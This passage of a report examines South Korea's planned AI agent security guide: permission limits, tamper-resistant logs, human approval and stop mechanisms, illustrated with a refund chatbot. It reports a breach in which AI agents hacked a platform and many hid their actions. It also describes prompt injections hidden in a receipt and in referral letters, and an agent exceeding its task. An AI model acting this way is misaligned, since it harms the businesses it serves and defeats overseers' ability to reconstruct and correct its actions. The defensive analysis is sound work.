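Guide 2.0 was probably not a response to the July 2026 breach in which about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Südkorea macht Regeln für autonome KI-Agenten* that agencies rarely write a whole document in a few weeks, and that South Korea was already publishing AI security guidance in July. The threat response manual of 8 July, for example, had a class for agents. KISA told Reuters that the guide covers agents broadly and does not specifically target high-performance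 models like those in the breach. Cornelißen takes this as a denial that the breach prompted the guide, but it sounds more like a statement about scope.

The News International also writes of "mandatory control principles", which is probably a mistake. The existing guide is advisory, and Cornelißen describes guidelines that carry no fine or licensing requirement. 김 notes that KISA has not said whether the revised guide will be binding.

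### The four reported controls

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example now lets its chatbot issue refunds, about 400 a day. The shop's measures below are illustrative because KISA has not published its own wording.

**Limits on permissions and access** are meant to stop an agent from doing more than its job requires. Suppose a customer uploads a receipt with hidden text instructing a refund agent to send 900,000 won to a new account. The attack fails even if the model follows the instruction, as long as the refund software refunds only that customer's orders, only to the original card, and never for more than the purchase price.

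The same limits help when there is no attacker. 오우양신, who heads security products at Alibaba Cloud, argues in *정상 작동하는 AI 에이전트가 더 위험할 수 있다* (2026) that an agent with valid permissions can harm a company by going beyond its task. The shop's agent might settle a complaint about one late parcel by cancelling all of the customer's orders.

The main drawback is the design work. Someone has to list what the agent needs, build narrow tools for it instead of giving it an employee's login, and update both when the job changes. The agent will also be unable to handle some legitimate requests, such as a refund to a customer whose card has expired, so staff will have to handle them.

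After an incident, the shop needs **tamper-resistant records** to find out what the agent did. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face hack tried to hide what they had done, so a log that the agent can edit isn't much use.

A common solution is to give each log entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an entry from Tuesday, its hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry. An intruder with enough access could recompute the whole chain, so the shop also keeps copies of the latest hash on a separate system. These checks show whether an entry was changed later, but not whether it was true when written. The refund software, rather than the agent, should therefore write the log.

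Decisions are harder to record than actions. A model's explanation of why it paid a refund may not match the actual cause, so the shop should also keep the messages and documents it received. RaonSecure, a Korean seller of identity systems, would add the name of whoever delegated the task, according to its technology chief (김, 2026, *김태진 라온시큐어 CTO "에이전트 생성 즉시 DID 기반 고유 식별자 발급*). Storing all this is fairly cheap, but the logs do little good unless somebody reads them, and they will be full of customers' personal information, which the shop then has to protect.

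**Human approval** is meant to prevent serious mistakes, especially ones the shop cannot undo. Samsung SDS's *Security Threats in the Agentic AI Era* cites OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the existing principle that users must approve high-risk tasks.

The staff time needed depends almost entirely on which refunds the shop chooses to check. If a check takes three minutes, approving all 400 refunds takes 20 hours of staff time a day. If only refunds above 100,000 won need approval, and one in twenty is that large, it takes one hour. The shop would also need a daily limit per customer, because otherwise an attacker could get the agent to pay ten refunds of 90,000 won each without approval.

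Approval can easily become a formality, because someone who has approved fifty good refunds may not look closely at the next one. The approver also needs to see the actual order and payment details, because a manipulated agent can write a convincing summary of a bad refund.

**The means to intervene or stop the agent** limits damage that is already under way. An agent that pays a false refund every ten seconds will pay 180 in half an hour. Closing the chat may not help if payments are already queued, so the shop has to cut off the agent's access to the payment system and cancel the queued payments. *AI 에이전트 위협 5계층 통제 모델 제안* (박, 2026) reports that researchers at CSC, a cybersecurity certification association, similarly recommend both a kill switch and a way to withdraw permissions.

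The shop needs monitoring for this control, and someone with the authority to trigger it at any hour. False alarms will sometimes halt refunds for everyone, so the shop also needs a manual fallback procedure.

A small shop should probably start by limiting access, as with the order records, because a payment limit works even when nobody is watching.

### Sector scenarios and trials

According to 김, Guide 2.0 will also include proof-of-concept tests, which try an idea on a small working system before anyone relies on it, and threat scenarios for sectors such as telecommunications, healthcare and manufacturing. The July manual already has scenarios for those three sectors, so the tests may be the more useful addition.

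A hospital, for example, might have an agent that reads referral letters and books appointments. Testers could hide an instruction in some letters telling the agent to move the patient to the front of the queue, then run the same letters with and without an approval step. They should count the attacks the step stops and the genuine urgent bookings it delays, because a hospital manager needs both numbers to decide whether the step is worth having. Neither 김 nor The News International reports who will run KISA's tests or whether the results will be public.

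### The separate security model for physical AI

KISA is also preparing a security model for the physical AI industry, separate from Guide 2.0. Park Jin-wan, head of KISA's regional information security division, told reporters that the model was nearly finished and would come out by the end of December 2026 (방, 2026, *KISA "피지컬AI 보안모델 곧 선봬...AI기반 SECaaS 내년 시행*).

It belongs to a series that KISA writes for industries important to regional economies. The agency had finished eight guides by the end of 2025. The first five cover self-driving cars, smart cities, smart factories, digital healthcare and immersive content, and the latest three cover smart ships, robots and space. Asia Economy's *Security Guides for Shipping, Space, and Robotics Industries Released* describes the practical manuals and checklists for those three, which the ministry and KISA released to prepare for physical AI.

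A robot maker could therefore end up with the robotics manual, the physical AI model and a few common controls in Guide 2.0. It would help if KISA explained which to start with.

An industry document is useful alongside the common controls because a stop button has to work differently on different machines. A shop can cut off its agent halfway through a refund and at worst annoy a customer, but a robot arm holding a heavy load has to put it down first, and a delivery vehicle has to get off the road. Engineers must work out a safe way to stop each kind of machine, and a general guide can do little more than tell them to do so. KISA plans simulated hacking of the robot industry in 2027 and research into the economic damage that attacks could cause, which may provide some of the detail.

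### What industry has said

Few companies have publicly commented on KISA's AI guidance by name. Before publication, the ministry collected industry comments on the AI Security Guide, as MLex reports, and consulted practitioners on the July documents. Some firms may have raised objections then, but there seems to be no published record of what they asked for or what the ministry changed, so the consultation is not evidence that they approve.

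Much of what security companies have said about agents in general agrees with the four reported controls. Yoo Sang-yoon, who runs the AI security start-up Aim Intelligence, told a September conference that companies were moving from checking an AI's answers to controlling its permissions and actions, according to 박 (2026), in *[IT메가비전 2026] 에이전틱 AI 시대, 검증보다 '행동 통제'가 보안 핵심*. 박 (2026) reports in *“AI 에이전트, 사람처럼 관리해야”…명령부터 실행까지 추적* that a director of the security firm INCA Internet called in November for tracking an agent's work from command to execution.

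These firms sell products or services for the problems they describe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. RaonSecure, for example, recommends giving every agent an identity and sells identity systems. The advice may still be right, but the firms have little reason to dwell on what the controls cost, which is what a customer most needs to know.

There is much less evidence from the firms that have to apply such guidance. The best example is Kakao, which runs South Korea's most popular messaging app. Its AI safety lead, Kim Kyung-hoon, described the company's approach at a developer conference in October. 박 (2026), in *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*, reports that Kakao has its own core checklist for safe AI and guidelines for developing generative AI services. Kakao divides risk into three types, five dangers and twelve detailed risks, with a test scenario for each.

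Kim's main point about agents is close to the first reported control. With a chatbot, Kakao only has to check the output, but with an agent it needs to detect at each step whether the agent has gone beyond what the user delegated. Kakao doesn't have this yet and wants to add it to its services as soon as possible. If a company with its own AI safety team is still working on the problem, telling smaller firms to solve it in a checklist won't help them much.

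The article reports that Kakao issued an internal transparency guideline to match the AI Basic Act, but it does not mention KISA's guidance. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$21,000), which Cornelißen calls rather symbolic. One company's conference talk is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that large firms take a legal duty seriously even when the penalty is small.

Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, cites KISA in its undated article on agent security. The article refers to KISA's general strategy, "Security for AI, AI for Security", so the citation shows only that the company keeps track of the agency's work.

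Outside industry, the parliamentary study recommended writing security duties into law. It did not review KISA's documents, but its recommendation implies that voluntary guidance is not enough.

### Signs of use in contracts, audits and products

There is some demand for the kind of evidence Guide 2.0 may call for. The security company Jiran Soft reports that customers used to ask whether to allow or block generative AI, and now ask how to manage it and prove that they are doing so. Many want to record who entered what into which AI service and to produce material for auditors, according to 곽 (2026), in *생성형 AI도 보안 관리 대상으로…대응 영역 넓히는 보안업계*.

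This is a seller's account of its own market, and the article does not connect the demand with KISA. The auditors may just be checking for leaks of personal information. A tender that requires the AI Security Guide, or an audit report that uses its items as criteria, would be better evidence, but neither seems to be public.

Formal use would also create problems. 최 (2026), in *보안 컴플라이언스를 넘어 '검증 가능한 보안'으로*, points out that South Korean organisations with security certificates keep suffering breaches, and argues for checking whether security measures work in practice. 최 runs SGA Solutions, a security company with an interest in more checking, but the warning still applies to a checklist for agents. A company can truthfully tick "high-risk actions require approval" even if its only approver clicks through 300 requests a day.

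### Whether small firms can apply the guidance

KISA's figures suggest that many small firms could not apply much of the guidance on their own. Only 28.8% of firms with 10 to 49 staff had an information security policy or organisation, compared with 92% of firms with 250 or more, according to 방's report on the December briefing. Security budgets were below 5 million won (roughly US$3,500) at 70.4% of firms, and only 1% had budgets of 100 million won or more.

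방's article does not name the survey or describe its sample, and it gives the year 2025 only for the figures on security incidents. The Korean phrase for "policy or organisation" is also ambiguous, so a firm with a two-page policy might count under one reading but not the other. It is unclear whether the budget figure covers all firms or only small firms outside the capital region. The gap between small and large firms is wide enough to hold despite most of these doubts, but the exact percentages may not be reliable.

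The same briefing included KISA figures on how firms had responded to security incidents. The most common answer, at 41.4%, was that they had done nothing in particular. Only 11.2% had used outside specialists, and 8.8% had set up a response team.

Consider a parts wholesaler with 20 employees and 4 million won a year for security. It cannot afford a red team or a night shift to watch an agent. It can still do a fair amount with the four controls if it gives up some convenience:

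- It can give the agent its own account, with access to the stock list and nothing else.
- The owner can approve every order above a set amount, which may be only two or three a day.
- It can run the agent only during office hours, when someone is there to switch it off.

Tamper-resistant records are the hardest of the four for such a firm, because it probably rents the agent and the provider keeps the logs. The wholesaler's best option is to ask the provider before signing, starting with Cornelißen's suggested questions. These include which actions are irreversible, whether a person has to approve them, and whether a log exists that would let someone reconstruct what the agent did. Guide 2.0 would be more useful to small firms if its checklist had a short version for buyers like this one.

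### The support on offer

KISA also supports small firms directly, in addition to publishing documents. In 2026 it opened five regional support centres, bringing the total to 15, and trained 5,750 people. It gave 104 companies consulting and security packages, and helped 394 with "security as a service", in which a firm rents protection from an outside provider instead of buying and running its own. A training tour of five cities drew 560 companies and included 686 individual consultations.

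KISA also offered free checks for weaknesses in companies' internet-facing systems. By the end of October, 444 organisations had applied. Of these, 310 were small or medium-sized firms, and 43 had already suffered a breach.

These services are useful, but they reach only hundreds of companies, and South Korea has far more small firms than that. According to 방's figures, the budget for helping regional small firms with security fell by more than two-thirds between 2023 and 2025, then rose by about a fifth in 2026.

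Most of this help is also for ordinary cybersecurity. A scan of the wholesaler's internet-facing systems won't show whether its purchasing agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice. KISA has begun a trial in which AI agents act as hackers in its simulated attacks on companies, according to Money Today's *AI agent takes on hacker role* (2026), and in February 2027 it will invite applications for AI-based security as a service. Both use AI to test or defend a company's systems in general. The red-team testbed that KISA unveiled in October is closer to what a firm with an agent needs, but the firm would still have to find someone who knows how to attack the agent.
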